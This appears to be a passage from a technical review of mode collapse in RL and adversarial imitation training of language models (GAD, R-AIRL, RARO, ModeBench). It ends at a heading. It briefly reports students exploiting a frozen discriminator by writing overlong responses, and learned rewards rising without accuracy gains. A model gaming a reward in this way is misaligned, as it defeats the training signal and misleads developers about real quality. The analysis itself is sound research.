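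The example has two modes, A and B. The teacher uses A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, while the current student does the reverse. If all the negatives come from the current student, A's reward exceeds B's by ln 16, or 2.77. Suppose instead that half the negatives come from recent versions of the student, which used each mode half the time. The negatives are then 35 per cent A and 65 per cent B, and the gap falls to 2.01. A still earns the higher reward, but the reward depends less on one snapshot of the student.

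In this two-mode case, however, the smaller gap would hardly affect training. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, so any group containing both modes gets almost the same scaled rewards whether the gap is 2.01 or 2.77. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that old negatives affect the student only if they change the order or relative spacing of the scores in a group, and here the old negatives change neither.

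Old negatives can also cause overshooting. Suppose the student in the example has reached the teacher's 80/20 split, but the pool still contains equal numbers of A and B. Fresh negatives would give both modes the same reward, but the mixed negatives still favour A by 0.77. If the pool never changed, the student would end up using only A. Ma and colleagues avoid this extreme by keeping only comparisons from about the last 16 steps. They also prove that the pool makes the learned reward more accurate if it reduces random error by more than the square of the bias it adds. Whether this condition holds depends on how fast the student is changing.

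The experiments used 192,014 recorded responses from GPT-5 Chat, the teacher, to train two students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each student had one epoch of supervised fine-tuning and two of adversarial training. Half of each discriminator batch came from a pool of 4,096 past comparisons, each containing the prompt, the teacher's response and the student's response. These replaced fresh comparisons, so the discriminator trained on the same amount of data as in GAD. The student still learned only from its own fresh responses.

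Three language models judged the results on four sets of chat prompts. Averaged over the sets, the new method beat GAD by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the student and judge. It was ahead in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, but these aren't independent tests because they share prompts and responses.

The discriminator's accuracy was also steadier with the pool. In one run of 748 updates, its accuracy on fresh responses fell below chance six times under GAD and once with the pool. Below-chance accuracy means the discriminator scored the student's response higher than the teacher's more often than not, which might happen when the student changes faster than the discriminator can adapt.

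Ma and colleagues had judges score one response per prompt, generated by always taking the student's most likely next token, so the results can't show how many different solutions the student could give. The study is reasonable evidence that old negatives stabilise adversarial training, but whether they preserve a variety of solution methods remains untested.

### Solutions that drop out of the batch

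Even a correct reward has no direct effect on a method that the policy doesn't sample. If a policy uses a method once in a hundred attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has about a 15 per cent chance of including it. If the policy uses it once in a thousand attempts, the chance falls to 1.6 per cent.

A larger reward can compensate on average, but it makes training very noisy. Suppose the expert uses addition 49 per cent of the time and the policy uses it once in 10,000 attempts. The forward KL reward, p/π, is then 4,900. With batches of 16, only about one batch in 625 contains an addition trace, so the policy gets no push towards addition from hundreds of batches and then one enormous push, which most training programs would clip. Goodfellow noted a similar problem in GANs trained to minimise forward KL, where very few samples dominate the gradient. This may help explain why those GANs lost modes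 despite a supposedly mode-covering objective. Behaviour cloning doesn't have this problem, because nearly half of its training traces use addition however rarely the policy does.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, give a general bound for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. They treat each solution mode as a single outcome with its own adjustable score. If the scaled rewards never exceed a size C, the average size of the push on a mode with probability π is at most 2Cπ(1 − π). Both the chance of sampling a rare mode and the average push on it therefore shrink towards zero as the mode disappears.

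When a batch contains subtraction traces and faulty hybrids but no addition, training raises subtraction's score and lowers the hybrids' scores. Addition's score stays the same, so addition becomes less likely relative to subtraction. In a real network the modes share weights, so addition's score may also rise or fall for unrelated reasons, but the batch provides no evidence that addition works.

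### How a small lead grows

Suppose that every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer 0. This reward doesn't distinguish between two correct methods, but the updates do, because the policy samples the more common method more often and so reinforces it more often. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the rate at which this happens. With a separate score for each outcome and very small steps,

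d/dt log( π_A/π_B ) = π_A a_A − π_B a_B,

where a is the advantage, an outcome's reward minus the policy's average reward. If the policy is correct with probability P, both methods have an advantage of 1 − P, and the right-hand side becomes

(π_A − π_B)(1 − P).

The more common method therefore becomes even more common, and does so faster as the gap between the two grows. An exactly even split would stay even on average, but random sampling soon disturbs it.

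Sinha and colleagues describe collapse as inevitable and the growth in the odds as exponential, but "exponential" overstates the speed for equally rewarded answers. The factor 1 − P is the error rate, so the effect weakens as the policy improves and vanishes if it makes no errors. In this idealised model, d'Aliberti and colleagues show that one method still eventually takes over completely if it starts with a strict lead over every other correct method.

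The same equations link accuracy exactly to the balance between methods. Suppose a policy is right 20 per cent of the time and splits its correct answers 60/40 between two methods. If its errors are spread thinly over many wrong answers, the split reaches 90/10 by the time accuracy is 73 per cent. If it always makes the same mistake, the split reaches 90/10 only at 99 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rises more slowly when the errors are spread out, so the leading method has more time to extend its lead.

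Changing the algorithm may not help much. d'Aliberti and colleagues compare Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, with MaxRL, which gives successes more weight when they are rare. For a single problem in the idealised model, both follow the same average path at different speeds.

Sinha and colleagues also say that collapse doesn't depend on entropy bonuses or KL penalties. But their equation omits these terms, and a KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference policy's proportions. This pull can be very weak. For example, if the reference policy uses B for 10 per cent of its correct answers, the trained policy uses it for 1 per cent, and β is 0.001, the penalty outweighs the growing lead only when fewer than about 0.005 per cent of answers are wrong. This could explain why GX-Chen and colleagues' models ended up so far from their targets.

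Sinha and colleagues tested GRPO on a grid with four equally rewarded regions. Even with an entropy bonus, the policy put most of its probability on one of them.

### Drift after perfect accuracy

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that diversity can keep falling even when every answer is correct. They trained a small transformer to find paths through a network of 100 points, in which many pairs of points have several valid routes. A correct path earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training pairs, then kept losing routes until it produced only one per pair. As diversity fell to low levels, so did accuracy on new pairs.

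Their proof shows that the policy's expected divergence from an even spread over all valid next steps never falls from one update to the next. The growing-lead effect stops at perfect accuracy, so the cause is random drift. Wang and colleagues used the plain policy gradient, which reinforces every correct sample even when all samples are correct. Each update therefore raises the score of whichever route was sampled. The changes in the routes' scores cancel on average, but chance moves the split away from even, and nothing pulls it back. With two equally common routes, one sample per update and a step size of 0.1, a typical run of 100 updates would shift the split to about 70/30 one way or the other.

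This drift shouldn't affect GRPO in the same way. When every answer in a group is correct, subtracting the average reward leaves zero for each, so the policy doesn't change. But a discriminator's reward can vary among correct answers, and any noise in it keeps moving the policy.

### Counting solutions with ModeBench

To measure how much variety training removes, researchers need to decide when two correct answers are different. d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a set of five kinds of problem in which the program that checks an answer also identifies its solution mode. Researchers therefore don't need another language model to judge whether two answers differ, and differences in wording don't count.

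| Problem type | Task | What defines a mode | Known modes per problem (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Give connected points different colours | The complete colouring | 6.3 |
| Countdown | Reach a target using given numbers | The calculation, ignoring the order of terms where it doesn't matter | 4.5 |
| Python factors | Write a function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | The four divisors returned | 229 |
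| MathIR | Choose operations that solve an equation | The sequence of intermediate equations | 5.0 |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients that meet nutritional limits | The set of ingredients | 18.2 |

Only Countdown and MathIR distinguish between routes to the same result. In the other three, each mode is a separate valid answer. The models returned short answers that a program could run or check, so ModeBench doesn't measure variety in free chains of thought.

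Simply counting distinct correct answers would mix variety with accuracy, because a model that is right more often has more chances to produce a new one. The main measure is therefore pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD), the chance that two correct answers to the same problem belong to different modes:

PCMD = 1 − Σ q_c²,

where q_c is the share of correct answers that belong to mode c. An even split between two modes gives 0.5, and an even split among m modes gives 1 − 1/m. In the dice problem, the committed policy scores 0.02 and the lopsided one 0.41. The spread policy scores 0.5 although 30 per cent of its answers are faulty hybrids, so PCMD needs to be read alongside accuracy.

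d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each type of problem with GRPO, Dr.GRPO and MaxRL, using five random seeds. PCMD on new problems fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and problem type. The sharpest loss was in Python. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, and after Dr.GRPO this number fell to as few as 22.

In a larger sample of 64 fresh answers per problem, Dr.GRPO had also reduced PCMD in graph colouring and PantryPlan for all three models and every seed. Across all five types of problem, the number of modes beyond the first found in eight attempts fell by about 98 to 99 per cent in the smallest model and 42 to 72 per cent in the two larger ones. Accuracy often rose at the same time, so failing to solve the problems can't explain the whole loss.

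In Python, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, almost always wrote eight textually different answers to a problem before training. After training with Dr.GRPO, all eight were identical. Only 1.5 per cent of the groups sampled during training contained both right and wrong answers, so the policy could learn nothing from Dr.GRPO's reward in the other 98.5 per cent.

A KL penalty preserved variety in some tasks, as the theory predicts when the reference policy is varied. In PantryPlan, the smallest model started with a PCMD of 0.91 and ended at 0.93 with β = 0.3. In MathIR, the same penalty left PCMD at only 0.10 and pass@8 at 21 per cent. d'Aliberti and colleagues had more consistent success by storing one example of each solution mode the model found and continuing to train on it.

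### Frontier models give few solutions

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven commercial and open-weight frontier models, with eight answers per problem at three levels of difficulty. The second column of the table gives PCMD, averaged over the 13 combinations of problem type and level with enough correct answers from every model. The third column converts this to an effective number of modes, 1/(1 − PCMD), which equals 2 for an even split between two.

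| Model | PCMD | Effective modes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.320 | 1.47 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.302 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.264 | 1.36 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.239 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.226 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.215 | 1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.142 | 1.17 |

These models solved nearly all the problems once the checker allowed for differences in formatting. On the third level of graph colouring, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were correct, but two answers to the same problem were identical 95 per cent of the time. If the model had chosen evenly among the valid colourings, they would have matched about 19 per cent of the time. Drawing more samples added little variety. In 512 attempts at each Python problem, the model found on average between one and four of the several hundred solutions.

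The results don't show that reinforcement learning caused this concentration, because the same models weren't measured before that training. The prompts also asked for exactly one answer and never asked for variety, so a model could be able to produce several solutions and still give the same one each time. Reasoning settings had inconsistent effects. Turning explicit reasoning off raised Grok 4.3's PCMD from 0.154 to 0.364 but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.226 to 0.145. Whatever its cause, the concentration limits the alternatives someone can find by sampling repeatedly.

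### What carries over to learned rewards

ModeBench's training rewards come from a fixed checker, whereas adversarial imitation learns its reward from expert traces. This difference matters most for the growing-lead effect, which a good discriminator can reverse. Suppose an expert uses two methods equally, and the policy never makes errors but splits them 60/40. An up-to-date logit reward is −0.18 for the more common method and 0.22 for the other. In the equation from Sinha and colleagues, the log-odds of the common method then fall at a rate of 0.19. With a checker and a 10 per cent error rate, they would rise at a rate of 0.02.

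A discriminator that scores one trace at a time can lower the reward for an overused method only if its training has kept up with the policy and it can recognise the method from the text. If it mostly learns to detect mistakes or clumsy style, it will give all good traces similar scores, and the policy will behave much as it does with a checker. The same applies to a learned reward that developers freeze before training the policy, and small errors in its scores may also favour one method.

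The batch problem applies fully to a discriminator too, because the policy can't learn from a lost method's score, however high, until it samples that method again. ModeBench's results therefore give reason to expect a loss of variety under any frozen reward that scores correct methods alike, but they can't be used to predict how much variety a policy would lose against a discriminator that developers keep retraining.

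## Adversarial imitation systems trained on reasoning and long answers

In late 2025, three research groups used learned discriminators to train language models on long answers. Their systems, GAD, R-AIRL and RARO, differ in the divergence they would ideally minimise and in what the discriminator receives. GAD's discriminator scores the whole response. R-AIRL's scores the whole trace, but its training labels depend on the final answer. RARO's compares only final answers. The three papers report accuracy or quality, but none measures how many solution methods the trained model keeps, so most conclusions about coverage have to be inferred from the designs.

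### GAD scores whole responses

Developers can often obtain a commercial model's text but not its token probabilities. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, built GAD for this situation. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added layer that outputs one score. It receives the prompt and a complete response, so the score can depend on method, wording, length and final answer alike. For a teacher response y_T and a student response y_S to the same prompt, its loss is

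−log σ( D(y_T) − D(y_S) ), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The loss falls as the teacher's score rises above the student's. The student's reward is D(y_S), and GRPO trains the student on groups of eight responses.

When all the negatives come from the current student, the proof by Ma and colleagues gives an ideal score of log(p/π) plus a constant for each prompt. GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves AIRL's logit reward. An ideal version of GAD therefore minimises reverse KL.

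Ye and colleagues present GAD as a game in which the student maximises the discriminator's loss, but the reward that GAD actually uses gives the student a different objective. With an ideal discriminator, the loss equals ln 2 minus the JS between two distributions over ordered pairs, one with the teacher's response first and one with the student's first. A student that maximised the loss would therefore minimise this JS. In the dice problem, this would push against the spread policy's hybrids about 6 times as strongly as it would push towards the committed policy's missing method, close to GAIL's ratio of 5. With GAD's actual reward, the ratio is 17, as in AIRL.

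The dataset has only one teacher response per prompt, so the discriminator can learn that the teacher uses several methods only by generalising across prompts. GAD begins with a one-epoch warm-up that trains the student by behaviour cloning and also trains the discriminator. The student therefore minimises forward KL at first, and any narrowing that cloning causes happens before the discriminator affects the student. For Qwen2.5-7B, skipping the student's warm-up lowered the score on the main chat test from 50.8 to 49.7, and skipping the discriminator's lowered it to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from cloning alone.

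When Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator on a fixed student and then froze it, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps and wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens. With a discriminator that kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. This supports the earlier prediction that a policy will overshoot against an outdated reward, although here the policy drifted towards longer responses rather than towards one method.

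The only direct test of mode-seeking in the paper uses toy data. The teacher is a mixture of Gaussians over the outcomes 0 to 9, and the student is a single Gaussian. Cloning spread the student's probability across all the outcomes, while GAD concentrated it on modes the student could reach, as expected when minimising reverse KL with a single-peaked student. Ye and colleagues also say that mode-seeking makes distillation more effective in language models, but they did not measure whether those models were mode-seeking.

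GAD was tested mainly on chat, not mathematics. Five student models learned from about 200,000 prompts with responses from GPT-5 Chat, and GPT-4o scored their answers on four sets of prompts. GAD beat cloning in all 20 combinations of student and prompt set, by 0.5 to 2.2 points. The largest student, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 52.1 on the main set with GAD, compared with 50.6 with cloning and 51.7 for the teacher. In almost all comparisons, human annotators preferred GAD's responses more than half the time.

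A student can outscore its teacher without matching it more closely. On the main test set, GPT-5 Chat's responses averaged 329 tokens and the cloned 14B student's averaged 319, but the GAD student's averaged 439. Length is an easy feature for a discriminator to learn, so GAD probably stopped well short of its ideal optimum. Cloned students also shared more short phrases with the teacher than GAD students did. These results are poor evidence that GAD reproduced the teacher's distribution, though it may still have transferred more useful behaviour.

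*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later tested GAD on competition mathematics, with Qwen3-4B as the student and GPT-5.2 as the teacher. GAD raised the student's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, only from 24.2 to 27.5 per cent. Under the same training recipe, accuracy reached 62.5 per cent when the teacher gave each student response an overall score instead. Hong and colleagues ran GAD as a baseline for their own method and may not have tuned it as carefully, but the gap is large enough to suggest that GAD's discriminator was much worse than the teacher at judging mathematical correctness.

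### R-AIRL takes its labels from the answer

A discriminator trained to label all expert traces positive and all policy traces negative can succeed by recognising the expert's style. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the labels to avoid this. Their positives are the expert traces and any policy trace that reaches the expert's final answer. Their negatives are policy traces with other answers and expert traces into which they introduced errors. For GSM8K's school word problems, they flipped signs, altered numbers or moved an intermediate number into the final answer.

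Suppose the recorded solution to the dice problem uses subtraction. A policy trace that reaches 11/36 by addition is still a positive example, while a hybrid that reaches 25/36 is a negative one. GAD would train its discriminator to score both student responses below the teacher's.

The new labels also change the objective. Let c be the distribution of corrupted traces, and let a(y) be 1 if trace y reaches the expert's answer and 0 otherwise. If training uses equal numbers of expert, corrupted and policy traces, the ideal discriminator's odds are

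D/(1 − D) = ( p + a·π ) / ( c + (1 − a)·π ).

If a sound trace with the right answer never appears among the corrupted traces, the denominator is zero, so the odds are infinite whichever method the trace uses. A wrong trace that the expert never writes has odds of zero. R-AIRL converts the odds to AIRL's logit and clips extreme values, so its ideal reward is close to that of a checker that also rejects some faulty reasoning. Despite its name, R-AIRL doesn't minimise reverse KL to the expert.

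R-AIRL therefore doesn't penalise a valid method for coming from the policy, but it also gives no extra reward for using a neglected method. If addition and subtraction both earn the maximum reward, the more common one can become even more common, as happens with an ordinary checker. GAD's ideal discriminator would instead lower the reward of whichever method the student overused.

The corrupted traces matter because style still predicts the label as long as the policy makes many mistakes. Suppose the policy is right 30 per cent of the time. Without corrupted traces, all text in the expert's style is positive, compared with 30 per cent of text in the policy's style. Adding one corrupted trace for each expert trace lowers the figure for the expert's style to 50 per cent. Recognising that style then helps the discriminator much less, though it still helps.

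In an ablation with Qwen2.5-3B, labelling policy traces with matching answers as positives raised accuracy on GSM8K from 31 to 56 per cent. It also raised the correlation between reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47, and including all the corruptions raised it further to 0.54. The corruptions hardly changed the policy's accuracy, but they made the reward more useful for choosing among sampled solutions.

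#### Sparse and dense rewards

Fanconi and colleagues trained the discriminator to score only the last token (sparse), every fifteenth token (interval) or every token (dense). The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K. The last row is for a model trained with rewards from an ordinary answer checker.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.1 | 66.6 | 76.6 |
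| R-AIRL, sparse | 85.8 | 80.6 | 90.4 |
| R-AIRL, interval | 78.8 | 67.6 | 87.8 |
| R-AIRL, dense | 38.4 | 64.6 | 89.6 |
| Answer checker | 89.0 | 83.3 | 91.6 |

Across these three models and three datasets, R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of nine settings when the researchers picked the best reward type for each. It also won seven with the sparse reward alone, so the count doesn't depend on that choice. But outside GSM8K, the gains were at most 2.5 points, and each score had a margin of error of about two points.

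These benchmarks have one correct answer per problem, so comparing a policy's answer with a correct expert answer is essentially verification, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as free of external verifiers. The answer checker also outperformed R-AIRL in all nine settings. R-AIRL's gain over fine-tuning on GSM8K is therefore good evidence for reinforcement learning with answer labels, but weaker evidence for adversarial imitation.

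The dense reward scores each token but does not give the policy token-level guidance. The program averages the scores over each trace, compares this average with those of the other traces in the group, and gives every token in the trace the same advantage. The discriminator scores early tokens from the opening alone, so the reward may favour a method only because its openings more often led to positive labels. Errors in these early scores enter the average and so affect the advantage of every token in the trace.

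The learned reward sometimes kept rising while accuracy did not, especially with denser scoring. Fanconi and colleagues warn that dense rewards are more prone to "adversarial mode collapse", but they measured unstable training and falling accuracy, not the loss of solution methods. The model with 38.4 per cent accuracy had not collapsed onto one answer per question. Using its learned reward to choose the best of 16 samples raised accuracy to 55.7 per cent, which would be impossible if every sample for a question gave the same answer.

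Dense scores were more useful for finding mistakes. The researchers inserted one arithmetic error into each correct solution in a set and looked for the sharpest drop in the token reward. With Llama-3.1-8B, the drop fell within seven tokens of the error 81 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent by chance. The inserted errors resembled the corruptions used in training, which probably made them easier to find. A faulty hybrid would be a harder test, because each half is correct by itself and only the combination is wrong.

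### RARO compares only answers

In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov treat the reasoning trace as a latent variable, something the model uses but the data don't record. For a question x, a trace z and an answer a, they want to maximise the expert data's average value of

log π(a | x) = log Σ_z π(z, a | x).

This is maximum likelihood, so the ideal objective is forward KL between the expert's answers and the policy's. Computing it requires summing over every chain of thought that could lead to the answer, which is impractical. Cai and colleagues therefore use the two steps of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, with a reward on answers and an exponential target for the policy.

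Because the objective ignores traces, even forward KL no longer discourages a policy from dropping one of the expert's methods. In the dice problem, the expert and the committed policy both reach the right answer 99 per cent of the time. The committed policy's forward KL over answers is exactly zero, although it almost never uses addition. The spread policy, which uses both methods but often gets the sum wrong, has a forward KL of 0.31. Forward KL over whole traces strongly favoured the spread policy instead.

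The practical system also moves away from forward KL over answers. RARO's discriminator, which Cai and colleagues call a critic, is a language model that reasons before it judges. In the simplest version, it labels one answer as "expert" or "policy" and receives a reward of 1 if the label is correct. It does best by choosing "expert" whenever p(a) is greater than π(a), however small the difference. If the critic adapts fully to each policy, these labels give the policy the gradient of total variation, ½ Σ |p(a) − π(a)|, rather than that of forward KL. An expert answer that the policy almost never produces then gets no more reward than one it produces slightly less often than the expert does.

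In the final version, the critic sees an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question, and either picks one as the expert's or calls a tie. On mathematics, the critic gets a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so an ideal critic calls a tie unless it is more than 55 per cent sure. The policy gets 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. On poetry, the critic gets only 0.5 for a tie, the same as its average reward for guessing.

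Cai and colleagues use a single model as both policy and critic, and draw half of the critic's pairs from earlier in training. The table compares RARO with fine-tuning on answers and with reinforcement learning from a verifier. In Countdown, the task is to write an expression that combines four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a broad collection of mathematics problems. The poetry figures show how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the original human one.

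| Task and model size | Fine-tuning | RARO | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 1.5B | 2.3% | 7.8% | – |
| Poetry, 7B | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

The gains are substantial, but fine-tuning is a weak baseline here because it was trained only on final answers. DeepMath includes worked solutions, but Cai and colleagues withheld them from every method. On DeepMath at 7B, the strongest baseline without a verifier used the model's own probability of the expert answer as its reward and reached 49.3 per cent. The experiments show that a learned critic can teach a model to reason without example traces, but not that this works better than cloning good traces.

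Leaving the reasoning trace unconstrained also lets the model make mistakes and correct them. On Countdown, RARO's policy learned to try one combination after another, noting whether each was too high or too low, until one equalled 24. RARO's critic receives only the final expression, so it can't penalise the failed attempts, as a discriminator trained on an expert's polished solutions might.

#### Cycling and ties

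Without the stored pairs, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually labelled every comparison a tie. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the policy cycling through strategies that the critic could no longer detect, as Goodfellow's image generator moved from one cluster to the next. Removing the stored pairs lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3 to 35.4 per cent. Removing the tie option instead lowered it to 38.6 per cent, and judging answers one at a time lowered it to 36.9 per cent.

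On poetry, the rewards and the validation score oscillated even in the full system, though the score rose overall. Cai and colleagues leave open whether the oscillation is harmful or reflects several equally valid styles. A policy that alternates between styles during training could still have only one when training stops. Samples from several checkpoints would help settle this, but the paper reports no measure of variety for its poems.

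In the full system, the critic labelled about 70 per cent of pairs as ties after about 150 steps. If it treats all correct answers as ties with the expert's, they all receive a reward of 0.6, and the reward does nothing to restore a rare method. Countdown would have been convenient for checking this, because different expressions can make 24 and a program can compare them, but Cai and colleagues measured only accuracy.

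Their closest evidence on coverage comes from repeated sampling on DeepMath. Using the critic to run a knockout tournament among 16 answers from the 7B model raised accuracy from 57.8 to 68.4 per cent. A tournament can return a correct answer only if one of the samples is correct, so pass@16 must be at least 68.4 per cent. The policy could therefore solve some problems that it usually got wrong, but these results don't show how many methods it used.

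### An unusual method, style or answer

The three systems penalise different departures from the expert. The table describes their ideal behaviour.

| | GAD | R-AIRL | RARO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid method the expert rarely uses | Low reward if the policy uses it more often than the expert | Full reward if the answer matches | No effect unless it changes the answer |
| Sound reasoning in an unusual style | Low reward if rare in the teacher's text | Little or no penalty | No effect unless it shows in the answer |
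| Valid answer that differs from the recorded one | Depends on how often the teacher gives it | Negative label | A tie if the critic judges only correctness |

The last row matters for problems with several valid answers. If the task is to name a prime above 100 and the recorded answer is 101, R-AIRL labels a trace that ends in 103 as negative. RARO's critic could call the two answers a tie, and for mathematics it is prompted to judge which answer is correct, but training rewards it for finding the expert's answer. GPT-5 wrote the Countdown solutions, and it may tend to write certain kinds of expression. If the critic can use this to identify GPT-5's solution more than 55 per cent of the time, it earns more reward by choosing an answer than by calling a tie, and a valid but unusual expression would lose the comparison.

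Of these designs, only whole-trace scoring can push a policy back towards a neglected method, because the answer alone may not show which method was used. It also makes the reward sensitive to style. Hong and colleagues scored a fixed set of attempts at AIME problems by the teacher's log-probability. A correct attempt scored higher than a wrong one in only 35 per cent of comparisons, which is worse than guessing. They suggest that the teacher gave high probability to fluent but flawed reasoning and lower probability to correct work in another style. The result doesn't apply directly to GAD, because an ideal GAD reward also subtracts the student's log-probability, but resemblance to a teacher's text is clearly a poor measure of correctness.

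Relying on one expert solution per problem is another difficulty. Hong and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a written list of criteria, which the teacher model drew up by comparing teacher and student solutions. The student reached 65.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME with four teacher solutions per problem, but 47.1 per cent with one. Hong and colleagues argue that criteria drawn from a single solution penalise other valid routes. However, the experiment didn't measure which methods the student used, only its accuracy, so the extra solutions could have helped in other ways. All three adversarial systems compare the policy with a single recorded solution or answer for each problem.

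### Successors in 2026

Two later systems also hide the reasoning trace from the discriminator. VARL (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026, *Right in the Right Way*) multiplies a verifier's reward by D, the discriminator's probability that a human wrote the output. RAL (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*) uses no verifier and rewards any response in the right format with D alone.

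Damani and colleagues say that this reward minimises the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, Σ (p − π)²/(p + π), and Bou and colleagues repeat the point in support of their own choice. The average reward does have the right value, since the divergence equals 2 − 4 Σ πD when D is ideal. But reinforcement learning holds D fixed during each step, and the gradient then belongs to another divergence:

∂KL(p‖m)/∂π = −p/(p + π) = −D,

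where m is again the equal mixture of p and π. The reward for Vincze–Le Cam would be D². This is the same confusion between value and gradient that affects FAIRL, but it does less damage here, because KL(p‖m) is a proper divergence and is zero only for a perfect copy.

The reward can't exceed 1. This bound makes training steadier, but a nearly lost method gets only a modest bonus, which weakens the correction that would bring it back. In the dice problem, the push against the spread policy's hybrids is 18 times as strong as the push towards the committed policy's missing method, about the same ratio as under reverse KL. KL(p‖m) itself is almost equal for the two policies, at 0.129 for the spread policy and 0.134 for the committed one.

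The discriminator in VARL discourages a valid but unusual method. In a bug-fixing task, a model trained only to pass tests learned to rewrite programs from scratch, whereas people usually make small edits. With the discriminator, accuracy rose from 50 to 65 per cent while the size of the edits stayed close to the human pattern. A complete rewrite can be correct, but the human examples seldom contain one. Losing it counts as successful imitation if the aim is to use each method as often as experts do, but as lost coverage if the aim is to keep every valid method.

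The discriminator alone did not improve accuracy at bug fixing, whereas RAL did well without a verifier. On four-digit multiplication, RAL matched training with an exact checker. On a task of writing arithmetic expressions in code, RAL with a 32-billion-parameter judge overtook the checker-trained model after 4,000 steps, although it trained for longer. Larger judges generally helped RAL, while Ye and colleagues had found no benefit from enlarging GAD's discriminator. One likely reason is that RAL's judge receives short answers, where correctness is the main remaining difference from the references, while GAD's discriminator can rely on many features of a long chat response.

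These two papers come closest to measuring coverage. Damani and colleagues labelled 200 generated stories by 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing, and compared the features' frequencies with those in human stories. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human distribution than those from a model trained only to write stories a judge prefers. But the measure pools stories from different prompts, so a model could match the human frequencies overall and still write the same kind of story every time for a given prompt.

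RAL's test with scientific abstracts avoids this problem because every abstract answers the same generic instruction. The reference abstracts were all biomedical, and the prompt didn't mention the field. Bou and colleagues report that the model moved towards biomedical topics while its abstracts remained semantically diverse. This is encouraging evidence that a discriminator can steer a model without collapsing its output. However, semantic diversity doesn't show whether the model covered the same topics as the references, and writing abstracts on different topics is not the same as solving a problem by different methods.

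## What changes when the KL direction is switched on reasoning tasks

In distillation, researchers who know the teacher's token probabilities can reverse the direction of KL while changing little else. This is a cleaner test than comparing adversarial imitation systems, which differ in too many other ways to show much about the effect of the divergence. Several groups ran this test on reasoning tasks in 2026, and their results conflict.

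### Direction and trace source

Fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions uses forward KL on traces written by the teacher, while on-policy distillation usually uses reverse KL on traces written by the student. If one method loses more variety than the other, the KL direction or the source of the traces could be responsible.

The usual pairing comes from the formulas for whole traces. Because a trace's probability is the product of its token probabilities, each KL splits into a sum over token positions t:

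KL(p‖π) = Σ_t E_p[ KL( p(·|prefix) ‖ π(·|prefix) ) ],

KL(π‖p) = Σ_t E_π[ KL( π(·|prefix) ‖ p(·|prefix) ) ].

The prefix is the problem plus all the text before token t. E_p averages over prefixes written by the teacher, and E_π over prefixes written by the student. Since a developer can compute either KL at any prefix, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, treat the two choices separately, which gives four objectives:

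| Who writes the traces | Forward KL at each token | Reverse KL at each token |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Behaviour cloning with the teacher's full probabilities | Similar to offline reinforcement learning |
| Student | Similar to DAgger | Standard on-policy distillation |

Cloning and on-policy distillation each correspond to a KL between whole traces, but the two crossed objectives do not. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, add that on-policy distillation has the same value as the whole-trace reverse KL but a different gradient. Training programs treat the sampled text as fixed, so the gradient leaves out the effect of early tokens on later ones.

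The missing part of the gradient can affect which method the student chooses. Suppose that teacher and student both open the dice problem with addition half the time and subtraction half the time. The student completes subtraction as the teacher does, but after opening with addition it writes a faulty completion 30 per cent of the time, compared with the teacher's 1 per cent. If the completions never improved, the whole-trace reverse KL would be lowest if the student opened with addition about 31 per cent of the time. Token-level training acts only on the faulty completions and leaves the openings at 50 per cent, so it lacks one of the pressures towards abandoning a method that whole-trace reverse KL creates.

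Zhao and colleagues also show that the token-level gradient of reverse KL is a policy gradient with reward log p − log π for each token. This is AIRL's ideal reward, but each token is credited only with its own reward, not those of later tokens.

### Accuracy and variety

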